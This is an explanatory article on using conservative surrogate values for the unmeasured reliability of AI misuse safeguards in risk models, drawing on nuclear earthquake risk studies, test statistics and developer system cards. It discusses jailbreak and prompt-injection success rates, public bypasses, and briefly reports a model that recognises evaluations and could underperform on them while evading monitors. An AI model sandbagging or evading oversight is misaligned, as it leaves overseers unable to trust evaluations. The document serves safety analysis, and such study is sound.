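# Conservative Surrogates for AI Safeguards of Unknown Reliability in Risk Assessment

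## What a conservative surrogate is in an AI risk model

A conservative surrogate is a number that an analyst uses in a risk calculation in place of one that nobody has measured, chosen so that the calculated risk is no lower than the true risk. In AI, the missing number is usually the reliability of a safeguard, which is any measure meant to stop or limit harm, such as model refusals, classifiers that screen requests, reviews of suspicious accounts, and checks on who may have access. The practice has a precedent in earthquake studies of nuclear plants, for which *The use of a surrogate element in seismic probabilistic risk assessment* recommended a stand-in for equipment that analysts had screened out of detailed study.

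A risk model estimates how often a harm occurs, based on the events that lead to it and the safeguards that should stop it. The method developed in the nuclear and aerospace industries. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces its first large-scale use to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. AI developers were late to adopt it. Their safety frameworks mostly set thresholds for what an AI model can do. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) points out that a capability score is an input to a risk model, not its output. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI now calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues, who held a workshop with 22 experts, found no consensus on what the state of the art is.

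### From attempt to harm

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) calculates risk as the product of three terms: how often something sets off a chain of events, the probability that the chain runs to its end, and the size of the resulting harm.

Suppose that people try 200 times a year to get a hosted chat model to write ransomware for them. Two safeguards stand in the way. A classifier screens each request and misses one attempt in ten. Account review then looks at whatever got past the classifier, and misses one in five. Each success costs its victims $1 million. (The figures are illustrative, here and in the examples below.)

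200 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 4 successes a year, or $4 million of harm a year.

The 0.1 and the 0.2 are each the probability that a safeguard fails when it is needed. The 0.2 is also conditional, because it applies to account review of people who have already beaten the classifier, and they may well be more skilled than the rest. Murray and colleagues make their step probabilities conditional in the same way.

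Working models have more parts. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) presents nine models of AI-assisted cyberattack. The models split the frequency of attempts into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each makes per year. They also break each attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods, and estimate the attacker's chance of success at each step. The arithmetic is the same as for the chance that a safeguard fails, because the attacker succeeds when the safeguard fails.

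### Two safeguards, combined by AND or by OR

In the ransomware example both safeguards have to fail before anyone comes to harm. Engineers call this an AND combination and multiply the failure probabilities:

0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02.

Now change the layout. The developer offers the model through a chat window and also through a programming interface. The classifier guards only the chat window, account review guards only the interface, and an attacker can try both. Either failure is now enough, which makes it an OR combination. Here the analyst multiplies the chances that the safeguards hold, and subtracts the result from 1:

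1 − (1 − 0.1) × (1 − 0.2) = 1 − 0.72 = 0.28.

So the same two safeguards let through 2 attackers in 100 under one layout and 28 in 100 under the other. If account review is unmeasured and the analyst assumes it always fails, the AND figure rises to 10 in 100, because the classifier still stops the rest. The OR figure rises to all 100, however well the classifier works.

Murray and colleagues give examples from hacking. An attacker must get into the target's systems AND run malicious code there, but can get in by deceiving an employee OR exploiting a software flaw. They add a CHOICE gate for mutually exclusive routes, such as smuggling stolen files out either over the network or on an insider's USB stick. Analysts usually draw these combinations as trees. A fault tree starts from the harm and works back through AND and OR gates to its causes. An event tree starts from the first event and branches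 forward at each safeguard, according to whether it works or fails.

Both formulas assume that the safeguards fail independently. Jackson and colleagues report that most current AI risk models assume this too, and that the assumption is rarely justified. Safeguards that share a cause of failure tend to fail together, which analysts call dependence. The true AND figure is then higher than 0.02.

### The missing number

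Suppose nobody has tested account review. The analyst still needs a number in place of the 0.2, because 200 × 0.1 × (blank) can't be calculated.

AI risk analysts often lack a reliable failure probability for a specific safeguard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that attackers "still succeed at a high rate" against developers' safeguards, and that safeguards vary in how effective they are and how well real-world use has proven them. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes the overall effectiveness of these measures as uncertain. These findings are a reason not to assume a very small failure probability, but they do not provide a value for one safeguard in one product. Test results often do not provide one either. Jackson and colleagues observe that evaluators design most tests for reproducibility and comparison between models,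 under controlled conditions, whereas a risk model requires information about what happens when an adversary adapts.

Leaving an unmeasured safeguard out of the model has the same effect as assigning it a failure probability of 1. Without account review, for example, the model gives 200 × 0.1 = 20 successes a year. Modelling a safeguard as if it always failed is known as zero credit. Conversely, an analyst who removes a whole route from the model because they are sure some safeguard blocks it is assigning that safeguard a failure probability of 0.

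The cyberattack models give the developer's safeguards zero credit. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have "complete access to the AI system's dangerous capabilities", either because they bypass the safeguards of a closed model or because they modify an open-weight one, whose files anyone can download. The developer's refusals and classifiers therefore do not lower the estimated risk, although the victim's own defences still enter through the estimates for each step. The assumption is close to the truth for open-weight models but a worst case for closed ones. It also means that the models cannot be used to measure how much the developer's safeguards reduce risk, a limitation of current practice that Murray and colleagues criticise in the same report.

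However, a success probability of 1 in a model does not always mean that a safeguard was given zero credit. In some of these scenarios, the analysts assign a probability of 1 to reconnaissance, the attacker's preparatory research, because an attacker who fails at it never launches the attack, and the number of attempts per year already accounts for that. A reader has to know why a probability was set to 1 before drawing conclusions from it.

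A surrogate is an assumed value that stands in for a component's failure probability or strength when nobody has measured it. It can give a safeguard such as account review partial credit, rather than leaving it out or trusting it fully. For example, an analyst might enter 0.5 for account review, arguing that it surely catches at least half of the attackers who reach it. The most pessimistic surrogate gives the safeguard zero credit.

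### The other meaning of "surrogate"

In statistics and engineering, "surrogate" usually refers instead to a surrogate model, or meta-model, which is a fast approximation of a slow computer simulation. *Computing conservative probabilities of rare events with surrogates* (Bousquet, 2024) describes the typical case, in which a simulation of a critical industrial system is too slow to run the huge number of times needed to observe a rare failure. The analyst runs it a few times, fits a statistical function to the results, and uses that function instead. *Convergence of Varied Surrogate Models for Seismic Dynamic PRA/PSA* (Cohn, Hur and colleagues, 2018) uses the term this way for earthquake risk, so both meanings appear within one field.

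Unlike a conservative surrogate, a surrogate model has an original, so anyone who doubts the approximation can run the simulation again and compare. An untested account review has no measured original to compare with, which is why the analyst needed a stand-in. A surrogate model should be close to its original, while a conservative surrogate should err on the safe side. For example, a statistical function fitted to a few hundred computationally demanding simulated attacks is a surrogate model, and the 0.5 for account review is a conservative surrogate.

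Bousquet combines the two ideas by studying how to get a conservative failure probability, meaning an upper bound on the true one, from a surrogate model. Bousquet also wants the bound to have the same order of magnitude as the true value. This is a sensible requirement for any conservative number, since an upper bound can be correct but too loose to be useful.

### Conservative values and best estimates

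A choice is conservative when it makes the calculated risk no lower than the true risk. In the ransomware example, assuming that account review misses an attacker with probability 0.5 gives 10 successful attacks a year. That assumption is conservative if account review actually misses one attacker in five, but not if it misses three in five. Even if the analyst meant to be cautious, someone has to show that the chosen number is high enough.

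Official usage is a little looser. The NRC's 2013 *Glossary of Risk-Related Terms in Support of Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* defines a conservative analysis as one whose outcome "is meant to be less favorable than the expected outcome". The extreme case is a bounding analysis, in which the analyst assumes the worst possible impact on risk, for instance by setting the probability of a human error to 1.0. Giving an AI safeguard zero credit applies the same idea. A best estimate uses the most realistic assumptions available, without leaning towards caution or optimism. If account review missed one attacker in five in a realistic test, the best estimate of its miss probability would be 0.2.

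Touzet and colleagues reproduce a scale of methods from the risk analyst Paté-Cornell that runs from the worst case, through plausible upper bounds and best estimates, to full probability curves. Zero credit corresponds roughly to the worst case, and a surrogate below 1 to the plausible upper bound. A model that uses best estimates for tested safeguards and surrogates for the others therefore mixes levels, so its total is not a best estimate. The total is not a strict upper bound either, because the best estimates in it may be too low.

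Jackson and colleagues suggest that checking a system against a risk threshold may require conservative assumptions and upper bounds, while ranking mitigations may require only a lower bound or the direction of the effect.

### Capacity and demand

So far, each safeguard has had one failure probability, regardless of who attacks it. Engineers often use two quantities instead: capacity, the load a component can bear before it fails, and demand, the load placed on it, such as the shaking of a building in an earthquake. For an AI safeguard, capacity is the effort or skill needed to defeat it, and demand is the effort an attacker is willing to make. A classifier that takes 40 hours to bypass will hold against a hobbyist with one evening but fail against a criminal group with a month. A fragility curve plots the probability of failure against demand. A surrogate can stand in for an unknown capacity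 (for example, 20 hours) or an unknown failure probability.

### What more data would settle

Suppose the classifier has a known miss rate of exactly one in ten. Twenty attempts will produce two misses on average, but there is a 12 percent chance of no misses and a 4 percent chance of five or more. Risk analysts call this spread aleatory uncertainty, and further testing cannot narrow it. Uncertainty about the miss rate itself, which might really be one in four or one in a hundred, is epistemic, and more data can reduce it. Lecture slides from the NRC illustrate the distinction with a relief valve. The number of times the valve operates before it fails is aleatory, and its true failure rate is epistemic.

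A surrogate stands in for an unknown failure rate and does not describe how outcomes vary around that rate. The same distinction matters when reading a model's output. Murray and colleagues draw a value for each parameter from ranges given by experts, recalculate the chain for each set of draws, and report the spread of the results. That spread reflects only the experts' uncertainty about the parameters, not chance variation from year to year. A range of $2 million to $9 million from such a model would therefore express uncertainty about the average year rather than forecast the best and worst years.

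Even epistemic uncertainty can't always be reduced with a bigger sample. Touzet and colleagues distinguish estimation error, which comes from having too little data, from approximation error, which comes from a model that simplifies the world in the wrong way. Their example is an AI system that detects phishing. Attackers learn from failed attempts, so a model that treats every attempt as independent, with the same chance of success, will underestimate the chance of an eventual breach. Ten thousand tests with a fixed list of prompts would give a precise estimate of the miss rate on that list, but wouldn't show how well the classifier works against people who adapt.

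### Inflation and masking

A surrogate can inflate the total risk estimate, making a system look more dangerous than it is. It can also hide the real weak point, leading the developer to work on the wrong safeguard.

In the earlier example of a developer with a chat window and a programming interface, suppose that each now receives 100 attempts a year from separate groups of attackers. The classifier on the chat window misses one in ten. Account review on the interface actually misses one in fifty, but nobody has measured it, so the analyst enters a miss rate of 0.5.

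| Route | Safeguard | Successes a year in the model | True successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat window | Classifier (measured) | 10 | 10 |
| Programming interface | Account review (surrogate) | 50 | 2 |
| Total | | 60 | 12 |

The calculated total is five times too high, and the surrogate accounts for 50 of its 60 successes. The classifier looks like a minor contributor, even though it lets through 10 of the 12 real successes. Halving its misses would cut the true risk by 42 percent but the calculated risk by only 8 percent. An importance measure, a number for how much one component matters to the total, would rank account review first if the analyst computed it from this model.

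Other uncertain inputs can dominate in the same way. Murray and colleagues consider adding to their models the probability that testers failed to bring out an AI system's full abilities, perhaps because the system concealed them. They expect that this probability would outweigh every other parameter. In earthquake studies, avoiding masking sometimes means choosing less conservative values. For buildings and other major structures, the Electric Power Research Institute's guidance, *Seismic Equipment List Screening (Task 8)*, favours strengths towards the higher end of the representative range, so that catastrophic structural failures "do not mask the risk impacts" of the other equipment.

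## Deciding whether a safeguard's reliability can be measured

An analyst needs a surrogate only where the evidence can't supply a number, so the first step is to check what the test results for each safeguard in the risk model support. A safeguard is measured if its tests support an estimate of its failure probability, and bounded if they support only an upper limit. If they support neither, the safeguard is unmeasured and the analyst has to choose a surrogate.

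### What a run without failures supports

Suppose testers send n attacks at a classifier and it stops all of them. The observed miss rate is zero, but a short run of luck would look the same, so zero is not a safe number to enter. The run does support an upper limit. If the classifier misses each attack with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of a clean run is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5 percent chance. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

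n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and applies it to red teaming, in which testers play the attacker. Ten thousand clean trials support a failure probability of at most 0.0003, and supporting a bound of one in a million takes about three million clean trials. One miss in n trials raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two misses raise it to about 6.3/n. The approximation is inaccurate for very short runs, where the exact bound for a run with no misses is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For ten clean trials, this gives a miss rate of up to 26 percent.

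AdvBench, a popular public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model passes all of them, the upper bound on its harm rate is 0.57 percent at 95 percent confidence. But a model that answers one harmful request in a thousand would pass all 520 prompts 59 percent of the time, so a clean result is weak evidence that the rate is below one in a thousand. Kaur uses these figures to argue against critics who dismiss safety benchmarks altogether. At a harm rate of one in a hundred, 299 independent prompts are enough to keep the chance of a false pass below 5 percent. At one in 100,000, it takes about 300,000 prompts, and the largest suite Kaur examined has 2,100.

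### The limits of testing

Engineers of flight-control software faced this problem decades ago, because they had to meet failure probabilities as low as one in a billion. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long testing such a requirement would take. One failure in a billion ten-hour missions means an average of ten billion hours between failures, so a single copy of the system would have to run for more than a million years before it could be expected to fail once. Ten thousand copies running in parallel would need 114 years.

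Fixing bugs during testing and extrapolating the improvement doesn't make the test practical. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the failure rate per input fell from 0.98 to below 0.001 as testers removed the first six bugs. At that pace, the program would meet the requirement after 23 bugs were removed, but finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli also rejected the usual shortcut of running several separately written versions and multiplying their small failure probabilities. The multiplication requires the versions to fail independently, and confirming that would take as much testing as before.

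Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, approached the problem through belief. They took an observer with no prior opinion who watches a program run for t₀ hours without failure. The observer's probability that it will run for another t hours is then

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After a safeguard has run for 1,000 hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another 1,000 without failing is one half. Someone who wants even odds of a million failure-free hours after testing for only 1,000 must get almost all of that confidence from sources other than the test.

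They also found diminishing returns in the test record of a command and control system. Nearly twelve times as much testing raised the system's mean time to failure less than fourfold, because the faults that show up often are removed first. Any repair may also introduce a new fault, and there is no limit on how much worse that could make the program. The only way they saw to regain confidence was to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure arising from the fix.

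Neither paper rules out measuring ordinary reliability. Littlewood and Strigini thought accurate predictions were possible in many cases where the reliability goal was modest. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, though unlikely to be practical in every one. The miss rates of 0.1 and 0.2 in the ransomware example are far above one in a billion, so a few hundred good trials would be enough to estimate them accurately for most purposes.

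Some AI safeguards are also quick to test. Butler and Finelli calculated that 1.3 years of testing could show that a system meets the one-in-a-billion requirement if it receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second. They considered such systems untypical of real-time control. An automated classifier is much closer to the system in their example, since serious attacks may be few and testers can send it requests all day. Running three million trials may be feasible, but it is hard to make them independent and similar to real attacks.

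### Why AI safeguards break the assumptions

The rule of three assumes that attacks are independent, which they aren't when attackers learn from their failures. Kaur therefore counts an adaptive campaign as one trial, however many requests it contains. One failed campaign gives a 95 percent upper bound of 0.95 on the probability that a campaign succeeds, which is almost uninformative. Five independent failed campaigns lower the bound to 0.45. Kaur thinks the most likely way for evaluators to misuse the method in their own favour is to count individual requests instead.

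A campaign can still be good evidence if the analyst knows how strong the testers are. If a team beats weak safeguards nine times in ten and strong ones one time in ten, its failure to beat a safeguard cuts the odds that the safeguard is weak by a factor of nine. If the team instead beats strong safeguards 85 percent of the time, its failure cuts those odds by only a third. Estimating these rates requires running the team against a model already known to be vulnerable. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such models and almost never report the result.

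Many attackers can use the same bypass. Suppose a classifier misses one attack in a thousand for eleven months, and in the twelfth month every attacker copies a working bypass. The average miss rate for the year is then about 0.08, more than eighty times the tested rate, and roughly 17 out of 200 attempts succeed. No amount of testing before the bypass appeared would have revealed this, because the average depends on how soon someone finds the bypass and how quickly the developer responds.

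Public bypasses are common enough to warrant separate tests. For its *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI tested leading systems against widely accessible jailbreaks, which are methods of getting past a model's safeguards. Some systems resisted the types of attack it tried, while others had numerous vulnerabilities, and robustness also varied between subject areas. An analyst therefore can't use a miss rate measured on another developer's product, or on the same product's safeguards in another field.

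**The model or the filter changes.** Developers patch classifiers when someone reports a bypass, and loosen them when they block too many legitimate users. Strictly, each change resets the count of clean trials to zero, for the reason Littlewood and Strigini gave about repairs. A developer can argue that most of the old evidence still applies after a small change, but the old bound doesn't account for that judgement.

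**The test set differs from real use.** Dong, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, base their reliability estimates on the operational profile, a description of how often each kind of input occurs in service. They tried the method on underwater and ground vehicles, where inputs aren't chosen to make the classifier fail. Attackers search for a classifier's weak spots, so the profile of attacks shifts towards whatever works.

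Kaur notes that without an assumption linking the test to real use, a clean test result places no limit on the failure rate in use. In a comparison of two public benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries, the benchmark prompts resembled each other about three times as much as they resembled the queries. However, those queries came from ordinary users, and Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attack traffic, so nobody outside the developers can check how closely the benchmarks match it.

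Test prompts also tend to be written from shared templates, and a safeguard that stops one prompt from a template will usually stop the others. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 within each template, 10,000 prompts provide about as much information as 2,900 independent ones, so the bound rises from 0.0003 to roughly 0.001.

**The model may behave differently under test.** A model that recognises an evaluation might refuse more readily than it would in real use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, lists evaluation awareness among the limits of its alignment results. The model could underperform on evaluations without being caught when OpenAI pushed it to evade its monitors. In another test, Astra never attacked planted targets that its predecessor had attacked 55 percent of the time, but OpenAI warns that this result does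 not establish how the model would behave elsewhere. The concern applies most directly to a model's own refusals, and less to a separate classifier that only labels text.

### Five steps for evaluating safeguards

The UK government's AI Security Institute published a procedure for developers in 2025. AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve, which attackers they must stop, and what the developer is assuming.
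2. List the safeguards. Some stop a user from getting harmful output, some keep attackers from reaching the system at all, and some maintain the others over time.
3. Gather evidence that they work, from red teaming, fixed test sets and automated attacks, and have third parties produce or review some of it.
4. Plan regular reassessment, since new jailbreaks appear after release.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim that the safeguards meet the requirements, and preferably let outsiders criticise the reasoning.

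The first step matters most to a risk modeller because it settles what counts as a failure. Developers have no common definition, as Anthropic observed when it proposed a scale for the severity of jailbreaks in 2026. The scale, as SecurityBrief UK describes it, runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4. It grades severity but doesn't give the probability that a jailbreak will occur. In June 2026, Kovacs reported in the trade publication SecurityWeek that a researcher claimed to have broken Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Anthropic replied that some of the outputs came from elsewhere and that the rest contained only public information. The event counts as a failure only if the researcher is right.

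The third step allows for attackers who adapt, and the fourth addresses changes after testing. But the procedure produces a written justification rather than the number a risk model requires. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), which builds on the five steps, says the field lacks a systematic way to derive risk estimates from safeguard tests. It offers an example argument that safeguards on an AI assistant keep risk below a stated level.

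### What developers publish

Kaur reviewed nine public documents from leading developers and found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both failures and trials. Two reports from September 2026, OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, show the evidence available to an analyst. The Anthropic card's section on cyberattack safeguards includes results from three outside testing firms.

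| Published finding | Developer | Usable as a failure probability? |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers flag essentially every harmful example in a test set | Anthropic | As an upper bound, for requests like those examples, once the analyst knows how many there were |
| About 74 hours and 6,500 requests from one firm, no universal jailbreak | Anthropic | No |
| Over 6,700 prompts from a second firm, no output fit for use as a weapon | Anthropic | Only if the prompts were independent; the bound would be 0.0005 |
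| Useful answers to 2 of 200 queries from a third firm's automated attacker | Anthropic | Yes, for that attacker: 0.01, with an upper bound of 0.03 |
| No evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak | Anthropic | No |
| Refusal of 91.5 percent of cyber jailbreak requests | OpenAI | Yes, for refusals alone: 0.085 against those requests |
| 8.5 percent success for attackers with 15 attempts at prompt injection | OpenAI | Yes, for attackers who make 15 attempts |

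The 74 hours measure the testers' effort. That figure would help an analyst who models a safeguard by the time needed to defeat it, but it is not a count of independent trials. Whether the safeguard failed is also open to interpretation. Anthropic reports that the testers never got a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, but in four sessions they got one by also using a second, weaker model. Those sessions might count as failures if the risk model defines failure as "the attacker obtains help that matters", but not if it defines failure as a complete exploit from the safeguarded model.

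Dividing jailbreaks by attempts can give a badly misleading failure probability, as an earlier bug bounty shows. SC Media reported in June 2026 that about 100,000 attempts on Claude Fable 5, over an estimated 1,000 hours, produced two jailbreaks, each limited to a specific task. The division gives 0.00002, but the attempts came in long sequences from people who learned as they went, and anyone who obtained either jailbreak could have used it again.

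The finding of two successes in 200 queries is much more useful because it gives both the number of successes and the number of attempts. Half of the queries were plainly harmful and half were dual-use, meaning they also had legitimate purposes. Both successes came from dual-use queries. An analyst concerned only with the plainly harmful queries therefore has zero failures in 100, which again gives a bound of 0.03 on the failure rate. Both figures describe one automated attacker asking for information in a chat, and do not cover a skilled team building a working attack.

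Anthropic's statement about critical jailbreaks has no denominator, so it doesn't give a failure rate. Anthropic describes a critical jailbreak on a highly capable model as one that would be easy to find, easy to turn into an attack and effective across many tasks. Finding none is good news, but there could still be any number of lesser failures, and Anthropic does not expect its classifiers to be perfectly robust.

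OpenAI reported the 91.5 percent refusal rate in September 2026, against 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The card's jailbreak tests attack the model without its production classifiers, so the remaining 8.5 percent is the failure rate of the refusals alone. It could serve as the first failure probability in an AND combination, with the classifier's miss rate on attacks that get past the refusals as the second. OpenAI warns that its fixed jailbreak prompts do not represent ordinary traffic, but that matters less for a misuse model, which is about attackers. A bigger problem is that automated attackers wrote those prompts to beat earlier models, so people who tailor their attacks to Astra may succeed more than 8.5 percent of the time.

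The other 8.5 percent in the table matches only by coincidence. It measures vulnerability to prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that an AI agent reads so that the agent acts for the attacker. The testing firm Gray Swan used 1,810 known attacks and estimated the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts, averaged over the scenarios. An analyst whose attackers make 100 attempts can't simply reuse the figure. If every scenario is equally vulnerable and the attempts are independent, the chance rises to 45 percent. If attacks always succeed within 15 attempts in 8.5 percent of scenarios and never succeed in the rest, it stays at 8.5 percent. If attackers improve with practice, the chance could be higher than either figure.

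### Sorting the safeguards

A safeguard's reliability counts as measured if testers have seen the current version fail often enough, against attacks like those in the risk model, to estimate a failure rate. For example, 90 misses in 900 such trials give an estimate of 0.1, with a range of about 0.08 to 0.12. The analyst enters both the estimate and the range.

A safeguard's reliability is bounded if the trials meet the same conditions but produced no failures, or too few for a useful estimate. The analyst enters the upper bound on the failure rate rather than zero, so 300 trials without a failure give a value of 0.01. That value is conservative only to the extent that the trials were independent and realistic. If they came from a dozen templates, the analyst should raise the bound before using it.

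Every other safeguard is unmeasured, including one with extensive testing that nobody can connect to real attacks. A safeguard like that still needs a surrogate after seventy-four hours of red teaming, though the testing may be a reason to choose a lower one.

Whether a safeguard's reliability can be measured may depend on the attacker. A classifier's reliability might count as measured against hobbyists who copy published jailbreaks, because testers can run the same jailbreaks and count the misses, but it may be unmeasured against a criminal group that studies the classifier for a month. The analyst should therefore label each safeguard as measured or unmeasured for each kind of attacker in the model, and do so again when the developer changes the safeguard.

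Operating records fill fewer gaps than one might hope. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay by a former ExxonMobil engineer, distinguishes evident failures, which operators notice in the normal course of work, from hidden ones, which they don't. A flat spare tyre, for example, stays hidden until someone needs it. The misses of account review are mostly hidden. Five hundred suspended accounts in a year would show that it catches people, but nobody knows how many attackers it let through, so the record gives no failure probability. Account review will remain unmeasured until the developer tests it, for example by planting realistic test accounts and counting how many survive review.

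## The surrogate element in earthquake risk studies of nuclear plants

The best-documented use of a surrogate is in earthquake risk studies of US nuclear plants. In the 1990s, analysts used a "surrogate element" to stand in for equipment whose strength they had not calculated. Twelve plant studies relied on one, and in seven of them it was a dominant contributor to the calculated risk. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviewed the results, and later studies handled the same equipment differently.

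### Why engineers screen out most equipment

An earthquake risk study estimates how often shaking will lead to core damage, meaning damage to the reactor's fuel. Several hundred pumps, tanks, electrical cabinets and walls may affect the answer, and each would need a fragility curve. *Efficiencies in Capacity-Based Screening of Components in a Seismic Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Bhargava and Vasquez, 2015) describes calculating these curves as perhaps the most resource-intensive task in the study. Calculating one for every item would be impractical, and most of the curves would make no difference to the estimated frequency of core damage.

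Engineers therefore screen the equipment first. They drop inherently rugged items, such as compact manual valves. A team then walks through the plant to see how the rest is anchored and what might fall on it. For many types of equipment, engineers can also consult experience-based tables of the shaking that a well-anchored item should withstand. An item that passes needs no detailed calculation, which leaves more time for the doubtful ones.

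A pump that meets a table for shaking of 0.3 g (g is the acceleration due to gravity) will very probably survive 0.3 g, but the table doesn't show whether it would survive 0.6 g or 1 g. An analyst who then deletes the pump from the model treats it as unbreakable. If every item in the plant passed and were deleted, the model would contain nothing that an earthquake could break.

The engineers J. W. Reed and R. P. Kennedy described a remedy for this, the surrogate element, in an early 1990s report for the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI). Their 1995 conference paper, *The use of a surrogate element in seismic probabilistic risk assessment*, presents it as a way to account for the "capacity limit implied" by screening. The analyst adds one imaginary component to the model to represent all the structures and equipment that passed screening, and gives it a capacity that matches the screening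 level. If that level was 0.3 g, the surrogate is a component that would only just have passed.

### From shaking to a failure rate

The calculation combines two curves. The hazard curve, H(a), gives the number of times a year that shaking at the site exceeds a given level a. The fragility curve gives the probability of failure at that level, and engineers usually assume that it has a lognormal shape:

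P(failure at a) = Φ(ln(a / A) / β).

A is the median capacity, the level of shaking at which the component has a 50% chance of failing. β measures how widely the component's actual capacity may vary around the median, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a number of standard deviations into a probability.

Salmon and Whittaker (2015), in *Including Correlated Failure Modes in Seismic Fragilty Analysis*, build β from an aleatory part, β_R, and an epistemic part, β_U, which is uncertainty about the median itself:

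β = √(β_R² + β_U²).

EPRI's *Seismic Evaluation Guidance* (2012) gives 0.24 and 0.32 as general-purpose values, which make β equal to 0.40.

Screening uses a more cautious measure of strength than the median. The "high confidence of low probability of failure" capacity, or HCLPF, is the shaking at which engineers are 95 percent confident that the chance of failure is below about 5 percent. With both kinds of uncertainty averaged into one curve, it is the point where the component fails about 1 percent of the time:

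HCLPF = A × e^(−2.33β).

When β is 0.40, the median is 2.54 times the HCLPF. A component with an HCLPF of 0.3 g therefore has a median capacity of about 0.76 g.

The annual frequency of failure is

P_F = −∫ (dH/da) × P(failure at a) da, taken over all levels of shaking from zero upwards.

The minus sign is there because H falls as a rises. For each narrow band of shaking, the integral multiplies the frequency of earthquakes in that band by the chance that they break the component, and then adds up the bands. With four wide bands and an invented hazard curve, the sum for a component with an HCLPF of 0.3 g can be done by hand:

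| Shaking | Earthquakes per million years | Chance of failure | Failures per million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.4 g | 100 | 1% | 1.0 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 g | 20 | 15% | 3.0 |
| 0.6 to 1.0 g | 10 | 55% | 5.5 |
| Above 1.0 g | 3 | 87% | 2.6 |
| Total | | | about 12 |

Only one failure in twelve comes from shaking around 0.3 g, where the component's strength has been demonstrated. The rest come from stronger shaking, which the screening table does not cover. A surrogate's contribution to the total therefore depends mostly on the curve assumed above the pass mark.

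The calculated risk is only moderately sensitive to β because the curve is fixed at its 1 percent point. According to EPRI, reducing β from 0.4 to 0.3 raises the risk by about half, and increasing it from 0.4 to 0.6 lowers the risk by about 40 percent. With the HCLPF held constant, a smaller β lowers the median, so a low β is the cautious choice. EPRI therefore recommends values that are slightly low on average.

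### Choosing the screening level

A surrogate's capacity depends on the screening level, which EPRI sets by working backwards from risk. The level should be high enough that a single component of that strength would cause core damage at most 5 times in 10 million years, even if its failure alone were enough to cause it.

Bhargava and Vasquez applied the rule to two representative sites in the central and eastern United States. The screening level was 1.76 g at the rock site and 0.329 g at the soil site, a fivefold difference that arises because strong shaking is much more frequent at the rock site. A surrogate at 0.3 g would be nearly adequate at the soil site, where it would fail 0.64 times per million years. At the rock site, even a component at 0.7 g would fail 5.7 times per million years, more than ten times the limit.

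A high screening level adds work because fewer items pass and the rest need a detailed calculation. EPRI allows the shortcut of setting the level at about 2.5 times the peak ground acceleration in the site's re-evaluation. At the rock site that gives roughly 1.4 g, but a component with that capacity fails almost once per million years, so the shortcut permits about twice the risk that the main rule does.

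Bhargava and Vasquez tested another way to lower the screening level: ignoring the strongest earthquakes. If the hazard curve for the rock site stops at 1 g, a component at 0.731 g appears to meet the limit of 0.5 failures per million years, but if the curve stops at 3 g, the level needed is 1.388 g. To test the effect on a whole plant, they built a simplified model with 21 components, gave ten of them the screening level and left the others at 0.35 g. They then calculated the risk with the full hazard curve.

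| Capacity of the ten components | Failures of one such component, per million years | Core damage in the whole plant, per million years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.760 g | 0.50 | 63.9 |
| 1.388 g | 0.99 | 65.6 |
| 0.731 g | 5.17 | 79.4 |

Lowering the ten components from 1.76 g to 0.731 g raises the plant's calculated risk by 24 percent, although nothing about the plant has changed. Stopping at 3 g adds less than 3 percent, which Bhargava and Vasquez consider acceptable for this plant, provided the analyst rechecks it when the model is nearly complete.

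The 24 percent figure could easily have been higher. At the lower level, each of the ten components fails 4.67 more times per million years. Adding these failures would give 47 extra cases of core damage, but the model gives about 15. One likely reason is that an earthquake strong enough to break a component at 0.731 g has usually broken the weaker ones already, and the model counts core damage only once per earthquake. In a plant without weak components, the same surrogates would account for more of the total.

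EPRI offers two checks on a screening level already in a model. The first is to triple the capacity of every item at that level. If the plant's total risk falls by more than 20 percent, the level was too low. The second is to compare the risk from a single item at the screening level with the plant's total risk. A ratio not much above 3 or 4 percent suggests that the screened items will not matter even together. In Bhargava and Vasquez's plant, the ratio is below 1 percent with a screening level of 1.76 g but 6.5 percent with one of 0.731 g.

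A fixed limit can therefore be too loose for a very safe plant. If the core damage frequency of the whole plant is only two per million years, one component at EPRI's limit of 0.5 per million years amounts to a quarter of the total.

### What the review of the 1990s found

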